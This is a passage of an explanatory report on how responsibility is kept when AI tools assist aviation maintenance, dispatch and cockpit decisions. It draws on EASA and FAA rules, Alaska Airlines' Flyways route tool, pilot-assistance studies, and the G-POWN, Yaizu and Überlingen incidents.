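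The organisation must also give its staff work cards or worksheets that either transcribe the maintenance data accurately or refer precisely to the task in it. An AI-written summary can fail this requirement even if everything in it is correct. For example, "Replace the sensor and run the test" may be a correct instruction, but it omits the torque value for the bolts and the warning to remove electrical power. Organisations can keep cards in a computer system if they protect it against unauthorised changes. A tool that can rewrite cards would therefore need tighter control than one that can only open them.

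The organisation must also show that the maintenance data it uses is up to date, whatever the source. If it gets manuals through a customer's distribution service, EASA does not consider the subscription enough and expects a further check with the original author. The same reasoning applies to the copy of the manual that an AI assistant searches. If the supplier loaded it in March and the manufacturer changed the valve test in April, the assistant can quote its source accurately and still give Ben the wrong test.

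If the tool suggests a better way to do the job, the rules allow the maintenance organisation to change the instruction, following a procedure in its approved manual. The organisation must show that the result is at least as good as the original and tell the instruction's author about the change. EASA guidance gives three acceptable reasons for a change: the new method achieves the original intent more practically or efficiently, the instruction does not work as written, or the organisation uses alternative tools. Maintenance staff should demonstrate the new method to the compliance monitoring staff, who approve it if satisfied. The organisation should keep a record of the whole process.

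Suppose the tool suggests reaching the sensor through a different panel, which would save twenty minutes. Ben could propose this for later jobs, but he could not do it at the gate that night. The procedure also covers only how to carry out a task. If the tool suggested a new bracket to stop the sensor from vibrating, that would be a design change and would need separate approval, however well the bracket worked.

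### What the release certificate covers

Before signing, Chloe must verify that the organisation has properly carried out all the maintenance ordered, taking into account the availability and use of the maintenance data. There must also be no known non-compliance that endangers flight safety. Certifying staff state in their certificate that, in respect of the specified work, the aircraft is "considered ready for release to service".

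According to EASA's guidance, a release certifies the work in the order or contract, but does not necessarily mean that the aircraft is airworthy. The maintenance organisation does not have to find hidden problems that this work would not be expected to reveal. Whoever manages the aircraft's continuing airworthiness remains responsible for ensuring that it is airworthy before each flight.

The wording of the work order therefore matters when an AI system has made the diagnosis. If the order is to investigate and correct the valve fault, Chloe needs evidence that somebody has found the cause. If a planner instead orders only a new sensor because the tool identified the old one as the probable cause, Chloe could correctly certify the replacement while the valve remains faulty. A safer order would contain the original fault message and the troubleshooting task, with the AI diagnosis attached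 as information.

If Ben finds a second defect during the work, such as a worn cable, the maintenance organisation must tell the people who manage the aircraft's continuing airworthiness and seek their agreement to repair it. At a licensed airline, those people usually work in an approved continuing-airworthiness management organisation within the airline. Some airlines in the same corporate group may share one. Even then, EASA treats each airline as ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable, for its own aircraft's airworthiness.

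This organisation can see patterns that a single night shift cannot, so it should analyse recurring defects and unexpected part removals. If three engineers at three airports each replace the sensor and the valve message returns a week later, all three releases may have been proper, but the pattern suggests that the diagnosis was wrong. The continuing-airworthiness staff will spot this much more easily if the records include the tool's recommendation as well as the part Ben changed.

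EASA gives similar advice on repairs that blend out damaged metal. Engineers should record the dimensions of the damage and of the material removed or remaining, not just that they followed the repair manual, so that an auditor can check whether the damage was within limits. For the sensor, a useful record would give the measured resistance and the result of the valve test, because an auditor could check almost nothing from "AI diagnosis confirmed" alone.

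Some faults prevent departure but can only be diagnosed in flight. If the maintenance data does not describe how to do this, the aircraft needs a special permit to fly under EASA guidance, because maintenance staff have not released it to service. An airline could not avoid needing the permit by treating an AI system's hypothesis as a diagnosis and testing it on an ordinary passenger flight.

### Leaving with the fault: the minimum equipment list

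The aircraft may not need a new sensor before it departs. Airliners carry much duplicated equipment, and a minimum equipment list (MEL) sets out which items may be inoperative at departure and under what conditions. The airline bases its MEL on an EASA-approved master list for the aircraft type. Entries in the master list include a rectification interval, the time allowed before repair.

For the valve, an entry might let the aircraft leave if the crew keeps the valve closed and flies below a certain altitude, and if the airline repairs the valve within ten days. The airline would then be deferring the defect, which is a decision about the aircraft's condition that the tool cannot make just by finding the entry.

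The UK CAA's *M.A.403 Aircraft defects*, which keeps the wording of the European rule, requires any defect that seriously endangers flight safety to be repaired before the aircraft flies again. Only authorised certifying staff, using maintenance data, may decide whether a defect is that serious and which repairs can wait. This restriction does not apply when a pilot or authorised certifying staff use the minimum equipment list (MEL), so a captain may be able to accept an aircraft under the MEL without being qualified to make the wider engineering judgement.

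Under the EASA guidance, a category A licence holder may defer a defect only if the item is in the minimum equipment list (MEL), no troubleshooting is needed, and the authority has agreed that any maintenance action is simple. An AI diagnosis could make a difficult case look simple. For example, a short message such as "Sensor failed, see MEL" does not show whether anyone has established that the sensor is what failed.

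The diagnosis can also determine which entry applies, so the person who accepts it may in effect be choosing the flight's operating limits. An airline might have one entry for a faulty valve, with an altitude limit, and another for a faulty position sensor, with no such limit. If the tool diagnoses a sensor fault when the valve is actually faulty, the aircraft could be released without the limit and fly at an altitude where its air supply is inadequate.

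Some master lists reduce this problem by organising entries around the messages on the crew's display. For these entries, EASA guidance asks applicants to consider every failure or combination of failures that could produce the message. The conditions should be safe whether the fault is in the valve or the sensor. A captain using such an entry would need the tool's diagnosis less, and the airline could wait until the evening to investigate in detail.

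The airline must still agree to the deferral, under a procedure that its authority has approved. EASA guidance also asks staff to consider the combined effect of several deferred defects. An air valve and an electrical generator might each be acceptable to defer alone, but a long flight with both out of service might be unwise. The captain should be able to see all deferred defects that affect safe operation in the aircraft's technical log, and preferably learn of them before reaching the aircraft. A tool that opens the correct valve entry but has no access to the generator entry cannot assess their combined effect.

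### Search, diagnosis and instructions

European maintenance rules do not classify the outputs of AI assistants, but their definition of maintenance data can be used to divide these outputs fairly clearly by what the mechanic does with them.

If Ben asks for the valve's troubleshooting procedure and the assistant opens the current page for this aircraft, it has done a search. He works from the manufacturer's instruction, just as he would if he had found it himself. The assistant can still open the page for another engine type or miss a temporary revision. Ben can catch some of these errors by checking the aircraft and revision details, provided the assistant displays the original document.

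"The sensor has probably failed" is a diagnosis. It can guide Ben's attention, and he can then carry out the approved tests to find out whether it is correct. Much the same would apply if an experienced colleague had suggested the sensor. Even if that colleague were right nine times out of ten, the manual would still require the valve test.

If Ben follows the assistant's instructions on how to do the work, and they do not come from the approved data, he is using unapproved maintenance data. Examples would be a torque value that the model estimated from similar bolts, or advice to skip a test because the first measurement looked normal. Even if the advice is sound, it was not issued by anyone authorised to do so, and Chloe cannot properly release work that relied on it.

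Summaries are harder to classify. A two-line summary that helps Ben choose a procedure is part of the search, but if he works from it without opening the full text, he is using it as an instruction. The summary is worded the same in both cases, so a label such as "for information only" will not determine how he uses it. A better design would open the original task before Ben could record any work against it.

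This is separate from EASA's proposed test for whether a tool needs qualification, which depends on whether people independently verify the tool's output. A mechanic could verify that an improvised method works and still have no approval to use it.

AI assistants may weaken some existing protections against repeated maintenance mistakes. After a critical task, such as adjusting the flight controls, the organisation must use a method for catching errors. One option is an inspection by a qualified person who did not do the work. EASA guidance also advises against having one person remove and install the same type of component on several systems during a check if their failure could affect safety. For example, different mechanics might work on the left and right engines so that one person's misunderstanding does not disable both.

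That protection depends on the two mechanics making different mistakes. If both ask the same assistant how to fit a seal and get the same wrong answer, they can make the same mistake, even though the organisation assigned two people to prevent it. An inspector who asks the assistant what to look for could repeat the mistake.

A few hundred questions from a manual can measure how well an assistant searches, and questions based on past faults can measure how well it diagnoses. Neither test shows whether its answers suit what each user is authorised to do, so testers would also have to submit the same request from accounts with different licences and authorisations. They should include questions that the manual does not answer, because an assistant that always supplies a plausible number would be dangerous in those cases.

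### The wrong biocide dose on G-POWN

Qualified people can deviate from approved maintenance data even when no AI is involved. On 26 February 2020, both engines of an Airbus A321 registered G-POWN malfunctioned soon after take-off from London Gatwick. The crew returned and landed safely. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that maintenance staff had treated the fuel tanks with about 38 times the recommended concentration of a biocide, a chemical that kills microbes in fuel. The excess had contaminated the units that control the flow of fuel to the engines.

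The maintenance manual specified a concentration in parts per million, and the engineer had to calculate the quantity to put in the tanks. This calculation was not part of the approved data. Investigators concluded that the manual did not give engineers enough information to do it reliably.

The sum is short, which may be why it looks harmless. Suppose a manual calls for 100 parts per million by volume and the tank contains 10,000 litres of fuel:

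$$10{,}000\ \text{litres}\times\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000}=1\ \text{litre}$$

At 38 times that concentration, the tank would receive 38 litres. Someone who took 100 parts per million to mean 1%, when it is 0.01%, would add 100 litres. If the fuel gauges show kilograms, the engineer must also convert weight to volume using the fuel's density. Forgetting that conversion would produce a much smaller error than misreading the concentration, but the engineer cannot tell from the arithmetic which mistake is serious.

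Better separation between the two engines' maintenance might not have helped. The guidance on giving identical tasks to different people concerns removing, installing, assembling and dismantling components. Adding a chemical to the fuel does not fit that description, even though it can affect both engines at once. An independent check of the quantity would address the risk more directly, as long as the second person repeated the calculation instead of just reading through the first.

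A current AI assistant would probably do the multiplication correctly, but it might still use the wrong fuel quantity or assume a concentration by volume when the product's instructions referred to weight. Even if its result were correct, nobody authorised to approve maintenance data would have approved it, just as nobody had approved the engineer's own figure.

If an instruction is inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous, the rules already require the organisation to record the problem in its internal safety reporting scheme and notify the author of the data. An assistant that fills such gaps every time could stop those reports, because engineers would no longer notice that the manual was incomplete. It would be safer for the assistant to point out the missing step, decline to supply a dose and open a report. The manufacturer, or the maintenance organisation under its approved procedure, could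 then provide a table of doses for different fuel quantities, so that the next engineer would not have to calculate the dose.

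## Airline dispatch: an AI route proposal and two people who share responsibility

After a release certificate returns an aircraft to service, the captain and an aircraft dispatcher on a US scheduled airline flight decide together whether it should fly that day, by what route and with how much fuel. The dispatcher works on the ground and holds an FAA certificate. If software proposes a route to the dispatcher, the captain must also agree to the result, perhaps without having seen the software's screen.

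### What the two signatures assert

Operational control is the authority to start, continue or end a flight. The FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), section 121.533 of the US aviation regulations, makes the airline responsible for it. The captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for preflight planning, delaying the flight and releasing it. The dispatcher must also monitor the flight, give the crew safety information, and cancel or replan the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot operate safely as planned.

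Both people sign the dispatch release, the document that authorises the flight. Under section 121.663, *Responsibility for dispatch release* (eCFR), they may sign only if both believe that the flight will be safe. By signing, each person therefore states a personal belief about that particular flight. The dispatcher may delegate the signing but not the authority to dispatch, so an airline that let route software attach the dispatcher's signature would still need a dispatcher to decide to send the flight.

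That belief must be based on information about the weather and the aircraft. eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* requires dispatchers to be thoroughly familiar with the reported and forecast weather on the route before they release a flight. They must also give the captain all available reports and forecasts of weather that may affect safety on each route and at each airport the flight will use. If the aircraft leaves with its air valve closed under the minimum equipment list, the captain must also have a record of that, because an altitude limit could rule out the proposed route.

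Either the dispatcher or the captain can stop a flight from departing. If the dispatcher expects dangerous icing and the captain does not, the aircraft stays on the ground. After takeoff, the captain may not continue towards the destination if either of them thinks the flight cannot be completed safely, unless the captain sees no safer course.

Commercial pressure can weaken this protection. US accident investigators have recommended that airlines should not suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule, according to *AC 120-101 CHG 1*, the FAA's guidance for airlines on operational control. A tool that ranks routes by fuel and punctuality could put the same pressure on a crew without anyone intending it.

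### Operational control in Europe

European rules also make the airline responsible for operational control and require it to maintain a system for exercising that control. But EASA does not license dispatchers, so each airline decides which of its staff plan and monitor flights and how much authority they have. An American dispatcher who rejects an AI route can cite a federal regulation, while a European colleague doing the same work may have to rely on the airline's operations manual.

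EASA proposed clearer rules in Opinion 01/2026. According to Halldale Group's *EASA Puts Operational Control Competence in the Spotlight*, the proposals concern the work people do rather than their job titles. Airlines would have to identify everyone who performs operational-control functions and make sure they have the right skills. EASA told Halldale that if an operations centre does not define tasks and decision-making authority, responsibilities may overlap and "lines of accountability will blur".

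Stuart Fox of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, told Halldale that these staff would need initial and refresher training and have to demonstrate competence. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, moved dispatcher training in this direction in 2021, and airlines in IATA's safety audit programme have had to follow since 2024. Many large airlines may therefore need to change little in their training, but may have more work to do in writing down who can overrule whom.

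The proposed amendments to the EU's air operations regulation are not yet law. *Høringstekst EASA Opinion 01/2026* (2026), a consultation paper from Norway's aviation regulator, Luftfartstilsynet, describes them as still awaiting consideration by the European Commission. Even if the Commission adopts them, they would not give a second person the joint responsibility that an American dispatcher has. A European airline that buys a route-planning tool will still have to specify who must agree to the routes the tool proposes.

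### How Flyways proposes a route

Alaska Airlines began using Flyways, a route-planning system from Air Space Intelligence, in 2021. Until then, the airline's dispatchers gathered information from as many as a dozen databases and usually picked from a short menu of prepared routes, according to *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time* (Kahn, 2021). With a strong westerly wind, for example, a dispatcher might choose "Seattle to Boston Route 1".

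Flyways combines weather, wind and airspace restrictions with the flight plans of that day's other flights. It predicts where traffic will build up and how storms will develop, then works out a custom route in seconds. Some of its components learned from past data and others by trial and error in simulation. Kahn reports that this modular design makes it fairly easy to show a dispatcher the reason for a recommendation.

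If Flyways finds a more efficient route than the one the dispatcher is considering, it sends an alert, and the dispatcher can accept or ignore the suggestion. The airline still submits the chosen route to the FAA for approval. Pasha Saleh, then Alaska's director of flight operations, gave two common reasons why dispatchers reject suggestions. The route may pass through a storm that is dangerous now but that Flyways predicts will be gone when the aircraft arrives, and the dispatcher may not want to rely on that prediction. The dispatcher may also expect the FAA to reject a route that differs from its preferred ones.

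Alaska did not need regulatory approval for Flyways because the system only supports decisions, one of the airline's managers told Skift (2021). In EASA's scheme it would probably be at Level 1B, since people choose the route and carry it out. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the dispatcher's review. Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) quotes Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, telling a podcast that users who had worked with static displays for ten or twenty years now had to base decisions on a prediction. It also reports that Alaska's dispatchers needed some persuading that the tool would not make strange decisions for them.

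Alaska Airlines' *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways* explains that the system tries to improve traffic across the airline's whole network. This could complicate the dispatcher's review. Suppose Flyways sends one aircraft on a four-minute detour so that three others avoid a queue. That may be good for the airline, but the captain and dispatcher sign for one flight. They should be able to see that the detour is meant to help the other three, and that their own flight has enough fuel for it.

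### Acceptance rates and fuel savings

Alaska tested Flyways for six months in 2020. According to World Airline News' *Alaska Airlines and Airspace Intelligence announce first of its kind partnership* (2021), the system found a possible improvement for 64% of mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. If each of those flights received one recommendation, dispatchers changed the route of about one flight in five on Flyways' advice. But in Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool*, Saleh says that dispatchers take the advice about half the time. He may have been describing a different period, since Alaska expected acceptance to rise as dispatchers got used to the system.

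Alaska Airlines published newer savings figures when it renewed its contract in 2024, and Michigan Public reported the airline's latest estimate in August 2026.

| Period | Flights with a suggested improvement | Recommendations accepted | Savings claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month trial, 2020 | 64% | 32% | 5.3 minutes per flight; 480,000 gallons of fuel in total |
| First four years of use | 55% on average | Not given | 3–5% of fuel on flights over four hours; more than 1.2 million gallons in the latest year |
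| August 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 1 million gallons a year |

All these figures come from Alaska or its supplier. The savings are also estimates, because the airline cannot measure how much fuel a flight would have used on its original route. Dispatchers choose which suggestions to accept, so the savings on accepted routes do not show how much Alaska would save by accepting them all.

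The 2026 estimate is modest for an airline with about 1,500 flights a day. It averages roughly two gallons per flight, though a few long flights could save much more. Alaska also claims to save tens of thousands of hours in the air, which is hard to reconcile with the fuel figure if both are annual. Saving ten thousand hours and a million gallons would mean saving 100 gallons per hour, and a Boeing 737 burns several times that. The hours may be a total since 2021.

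For accountability, the acceptance rate matters more than the fuel, but it is hard to interpret. Dispatchers who reject two thirds of suggestions are not approving everything, but they may be turning down many good routes. An airline could find out by following up the rejections. If a dispatcher refused a route because of a storm, weather records would show whether the storm cleared when Flyways predicted. The airline could check accepted routes the same way, including those where the storm remained and the crew flew around it.

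### When the second person sees the proposal too late

Dispatchers used to settle the route once, usually about two hours before take-off. With Flyways, they can change it several times in those two hours. Later changes draw on fresher predictions but leave the captain less time to check each new route.

Suppose that, twenty-five minutes before departure, Flyways finds a faster route to Boston through an area where a storm should clear in time. The dispatcher studies the route for ten minutes, accepts it and sends an amended release to the captain, who is at the gate preparing the aircraft and has perhaps five minutes to spare. The captain can check the fuel and the alternate airports, but has little chance of judging the storm prediction, especially if the message lists only the new waypoints. Saleh says in Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight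 plans* that a person would need 30 or 40 minutes to devise some of these routes. Checking a route is quicker than devising one, but five minutes is still very little time.

The captain's signature has the same legal meaning as it would have had two hours earlier, but it adds much less protection. Suppose that each person, checking properly, would miss an unsafe route one time in ten. If their checks are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred:

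$$0.1\times0.1=0.01$$

If the captain trusts the dispatcher without checking, the two will miss an error in the proposal one time in ten, even though both sign. A captain and a dispatcher who both rely on Flyways' prediction can also make the same mistake, just as two mechanics who ask the same assistant can.

The amended release should therefore state what has changed, what the new route depends on, such as the storm clearing by 14:20, and how much fuel the flight needs to go around the storm. The airline could also set a cut-off, perhaps thirty minutes before departure, after which the crew keeps the agreed route unless the captain asks for the new one. If safety requires a late change, the captain and dispatcher can delay the flight until both have checked the change.

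A proposal can also reach only the captain. PR Newswire's *Alaska Airlines Renews Partnership with Air Space Intelligence* describes Flyways as producing recommendations for both dispatchers and pilots. If a crew reported severe turbulence, and ten minutes later the captain of another flight accepted a shortcut through it that air traffic control cleared, the dispatcher might still be monitoring that flight against its old plan. The dispatcher has a duty to pass the report on, but may not realise that this flight now needs it.

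The system could send the captain and the dispatcher the same proposal and record each person's answer, without counting silence as agreement. If either refuses, the flight should keep its existing plan or wait while they talk. The system should not send the proposal to another dispatcher to get approval.

FAA approval of the route is another check, but it may become less independent. The FAA has awarded an $875 million contract for a system to organise traffic across US airspace to Air Space Intelligence, whose technology Delta and United also use. Once the new system is running, an airline and the FAA could rely on the same wrong prediction. The FAA says the system will help controllers, not replace them, so controllers will need some way to question its predictions.

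### A recommended airport or continuous support

Pilots who have to divert face a similar choice of routes, with less time. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI system should recommend an airport or help pilots form their own understanding of the options. Thirty-two professional pilots made a series of diversion decisions in a realistic setting, using scenarios that four other pilots had helped refine.

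The researchers built four versions of the same system, all with a map and a table of nearby airports. In the recommendation version, the pilot selected the type of emergency and the system suggested up to three airports, ranked by criteria the pilot could edit, such as the fuel remaining on arrival. The continuous version ran throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, before anything had gone wrong, but it never recommended an airport. The third version gave continuous support in normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency. The fourth had no AI.

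Zhang and colleagues suspected that a recommendation makes pilots reason backwards from it. A pilot who sees "divert to Lyon" may look for reasons why Lyon is acceptable and give less thought to Geneva. With continuous support, the pilot may already know that Geneva's runway is wet and Lyon is busy, and can use this to judge a later recommendation.

The results partly supported this. With continuous support, pilots thought more about matters beyond the system's limits, and they accepted it better than recommendations alone. Combining the two led to faster decisions. But the benefit to pilots' reasoning could break down. The researchers had also predicted that continuous support would reduce overreliance, in which pilots follow the system when they should not, but they do not claim this in their main conclusions. The study gives airlines a reason to involve pilots earlier, but it does not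 show that they would then catch more of the system's errors.

Making people decide before they see the AI's answer can reduce overreliance, according to earlier research that Zhang and colleagues review. But users tend to dislike it, and they get no help while they are deciding. These drawbacks matter more when smoke is filling a cockpit than when an inspector is examining X-ray images in a hangar.

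The same approach might help with late route changes, although the study did not involve dispatchers. A captain who had watched the storm's predicted path for an hour would be better prepared to judge a new route in five minutes. Dispatchers can already do something like this with Flyways, which lets them explore alternatives on its display as well as accept its suggestions.

The system in the experiment judged airports by preset criteria, and newer systems can handle more kinds of information. One is the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS) from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) describes it as a research platform that currently focuses on choosing an airport in an emergency. According to DLR's *IPAS assistance system supports pilots in the cockpit*, the system's AI analyses large amounts of information and prepares it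 for the decision. This could mean a ranked list, continuous support or both.

Other researchers are working on assistants that share more of the task. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) reports work in the European HAIKU project on an assistant that helps pilots reroute. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* compares three forms of assistance for rerouting around bad weather, from decision support to collaboration. The pilot gives the assistant a general aim, such as passenger comfort or the airline's profitability, and the assistant looks for a solution that meets it. On a US flight, the dispatcher should know which aim the captain chose, because a route that suits the airline's finances may leave less fuel in reserve than one chosen for comfort.

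### FOR-DEC AI

FOR-DEC is a decision-making method that many airlines teach pilots: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The hyphen marks a pause for thought before the decision. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, turns the method into a cockpit aid. According to AVweb, it was one of ten finalists from fifty entries in EASA's "AI Olympics", a competition at the agency's AI conference in September 2026. Conference attendees voted for the medals. A place in the final shows that the project interested EASA but is not a certification or a test of safety.

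*FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, an undated investor brochure from Kairos Aeroespacial, says that the system would guide a captain through each step within seconds if smoke entered the cockpit. Kairos calls the pilot the decision-maker, but the brochure describes the decision step as "Select optimal response strategy" without saying whether the pilot or the software selects it. If the software presents one strategy as optimal, it is making the kind of recommendation that Zhang and colleagues suspected of encouraging backward reasoning.

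Kairós says it developed the system with universities and validated it in an Airbus A350 full-flight simulator. The brochure does not say how many pilots took part, what they had to do or how they performed without the system. Kairós also asks investors to fund certification, so it had apparently not completed certification when it wrote the brochure.

A convincing test would compare crews with and without FOR-DEC AI, and include emergencies in which the product's information was wrong or incomplete. A test for US airlines should also include dispatchers. Kairós says the product is compatible with airlines' operations systems, but does not explain in the brochure what a dispatcher would see. If a crew used FOR-DEC AI to choose an airport, the dispatcher would need the same facts and options in time to object.

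## The Überlingen collision: conflicting instructions and who was held to account

If a captain and a dispatcher disagree before departure, the aircraft stays at the gate, but when two airliners are on a collision course there is no time for discussion. Everyone involved must know beforehand whose instruction to follow. The rules left this unclear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154M collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Boeing was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots, and the Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona.

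Both aircraft had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and issues spoken commands to climb or descend, called resolution advisories. TCAS is rule-based, not AI. It reads the altitude signals of other aircraft, predicts when they will be closest, and reacts when the time left falls below a fixed threshold. At the altitude of these two flights, the thresholds were 48 seconds for a warning and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so TCAS is decision support, although its advice takes the form of an order.

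### The final minute

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the collision second by second. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, converging at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both because Germany had delegated control of this part of its airspace to the Swiss air navigation company, Skyguide.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev | Controller |
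|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | Has not yet acted on the conflict |
| 43 | Stays level | The pilot in command orders a descent while the controller is still speaking | Instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS commands a descent, and the captain complies | TCAS commands a climb as the aircraft starts down | Has just finished the instruction |
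| 29 | Descends | Acknowledges the controller and keeps descending | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS commands a faster descent, and the captain complies | Keeps descending | Is still dealing with the Tupolev |
| 19 | Descends | Searches for the Boeing on the wrong side | Reports traffic to the right at 36,000 feet, when it is to the left and already lower |
| 13 | Reports a "TCAS descent" | Does not react to the report | Does not hear the report |
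| 8 | Descends | TCAS commands a faster climb, but the aircraft keeps descending | Is handling a third aircraft |
| 0 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet | Learns of the collision only afterwards |

In the Tupolev, a captain was flying under the supervision of an instructor, who was in command and sat in the right-hand seat. A copilot sitting behind them pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the instructor replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot questioned the descent and raised the issue again when TCAS commanded a faster climb. The BFU believes that only the copilot grasped what the command meant, but he had no assigned duties on that flight and was clearly under the instructor's authority.

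The BFU assumes that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. His instruction came seven seconds before the TCAS advisory, and the crew had already begun to carry it out when the advisory came. When the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another screen.

TCAS can reverse its commands if a crew goes the wrong way, but only under conditions designed to prevent constant reversals. One condition is that the aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at almost the same altitude, so the system never reversed its commands. In a simulation with a software modification that developers had completed before the accident, TCAS issued a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

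### No clear order of precedence

A controller's instructions normally bind a crew. ICAO's procedures for pilots described TCAS as an aid and left captains free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. ICAO had also warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but the warning was in a volume of mainly technical specifications.

The instructions in the Tupolev's manual were even harder to reconcile. It listed looking out of the window and obeying controllers as the most important protections against collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. Elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory, yet the table of responses to those advisories was headed "Recommendation to the crew". The manufacturer's guide contained a similar tension. It described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but required pilots to follow TCAS advisories without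 delay.

The FAA had published clearer guidance in 2001, and the Boeing's operator based its training on it. European aviation authorities had also advised pilots to follow TCAS if its instructions conflicted with a controller's, but this advice had no legal force for either aircraft because neither home state belonged to the organisation that issued it.

The instructor could not easily tell which instruction rested on better information. The controller could see the surrounding traffic, but his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. TCAS recalculated every second, but the instructor may not have known that it would normally send the other aircraft the opposite command. He and the captain he was supervising had taken a TCAS course without simulator practice. Together they had made 16 flights that year outside Russia in aircraft with TCAS, and according to their airline neither had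 ever faced a real alert.

The BFU still lists the descent against the advisory as an immediate cause, and the manual's prohibition supports that finding. But a pilot who had learned to put the controller first had about half a minute to reconcile two parts of the manual while flying towards another aircraft.

### The near-collision over Japan

The same conflict had almost caused a much larger disaster seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided near Yaizu, Japan. TCAS commanded a Boeing 747 to climb and a DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS, but the 747's crew continued a descent that a controller had cleared (Fullbrook, 2002).

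A controller then tried to make the 747, flight 907, climb. According to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*, she addressed flight 957, although no flight 957 was in that airspace. The 747's captain thought he had too little thrust to climb without risking a stall, so he pitched further down. He estimated that the aircraft passed about 10 metres apart vertically, while investigators later put the gap at 20 to 60 metres. His manoeuvre prevented a collision but caused 100 injuries on board, according to SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* (2022).

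Japanese investigators had identified the problem a year before Überlingen. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) describes an interim report in which they blamed communication mix-ups and a manoeuvre that contradicted the warning system, and asked the Japanese government to study how pilots react to such warnings. Their final report, in which they urged ICAO to give TCAS precedence over controllers, appeared on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision.

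### The moment when responsibility passes

BFU made the same request in October 2002, asking that pilots follow TCAS whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after the advisory. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*, but BFU was still asking for uniform and unambiguous procedures six months later.

Pilots must now respond to an advisory immediately, even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. If a captain feared a stall, as the 747's captain did, the exception could excuse him from climbing but would not allow him to descend.

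The rules for controllers were already in place in 2002. Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow a TCAS advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. After the crew reports the advisory, the controller may give traffic information but may not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is clear of conflict. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft has resumed its clearance, or after the crew accepts a new one.

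Controllers are therefore responsible for keeping an aircraft separated from others only while they have the authority to choose its altitude. When the crew must follow TCAS, the controller can no longer direct the manoeuvre and is not responsible for its result.

At Überlingen, however, the controller did not know that this moment had come. The Boeing began to descend about six seconds before he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev. On a literal reading of the rule, he was no longer responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart, yet he was still directing one of them. The Boeing's crew did not report their descent until 23 seconds after the advisory, because the captain was briefly alone at the controls and other messages occupied the frequency. Both Boeing pilots then spoke at once, and a call on the controller's other frequency drowned out the rest of their report.

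The BFU recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to controllers automatically. An AI system that takes over a decision would need a similar way to notify people, since someone who does not know it has taken over may keep giving instructions.

TCAS performs one narrow task by fixed rules and coordinates its command with the other aircraft, and BFU concluded that a crew has no better basis for deciding in the seconds available. These reasons for giving TCAS precedence do not justify obeying machines in general. A dispatcher reviewing an AI route, for example, has more time and may know something that the software does not. *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022) still draws the same main lesson from Yaizu, "follow the RA", but that lesson applies to one kind of emergency.

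### One controller and two screens

Skyguide had scheduled two controllers that night for all the airspace managed from Zurich. At about 21:15, twenty minutes before the collision, one went to rest in a lounge beyond calling distance. He would normally have returned early in the morning. Managers had known about this practice for years and tolerated it.

The remaining controller had to plan traffic, direct it by radar, guide a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen airport and cover some of the supervisor's duties. He moved between two neighbouring workstations with separate radio frequencies. An assistant stayed with him, but she had no authority to control aircraft.

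On the night of the collision, technicians were reorganising the centre's airspace and had switched the radar to a reduced mode. This disabled a visual alert that would have warned the controller roughly two and a half minutes before the aircraft collided. It also raised the minimum distance between aircraft at the same level from five nautical miles to seven. The written instructions for the work did not explain these effects. Neither of the two controllers on duty had read them, though both were supposed to.

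The technicians had also disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup system had a fault. The controller lost time trying to phone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. Meanwhile, an alert in Karlsruhe had shown German controllers the conflict. They called Zurich eleven times without getting through. Their rules did not allow them to act outside their own airspace without first coordinating with the responsible controller in Zurich. The BFU thinks a warning on the emergency frequency would probably have caused confusion without preventing the collision, so it does not fault them for following the rule.

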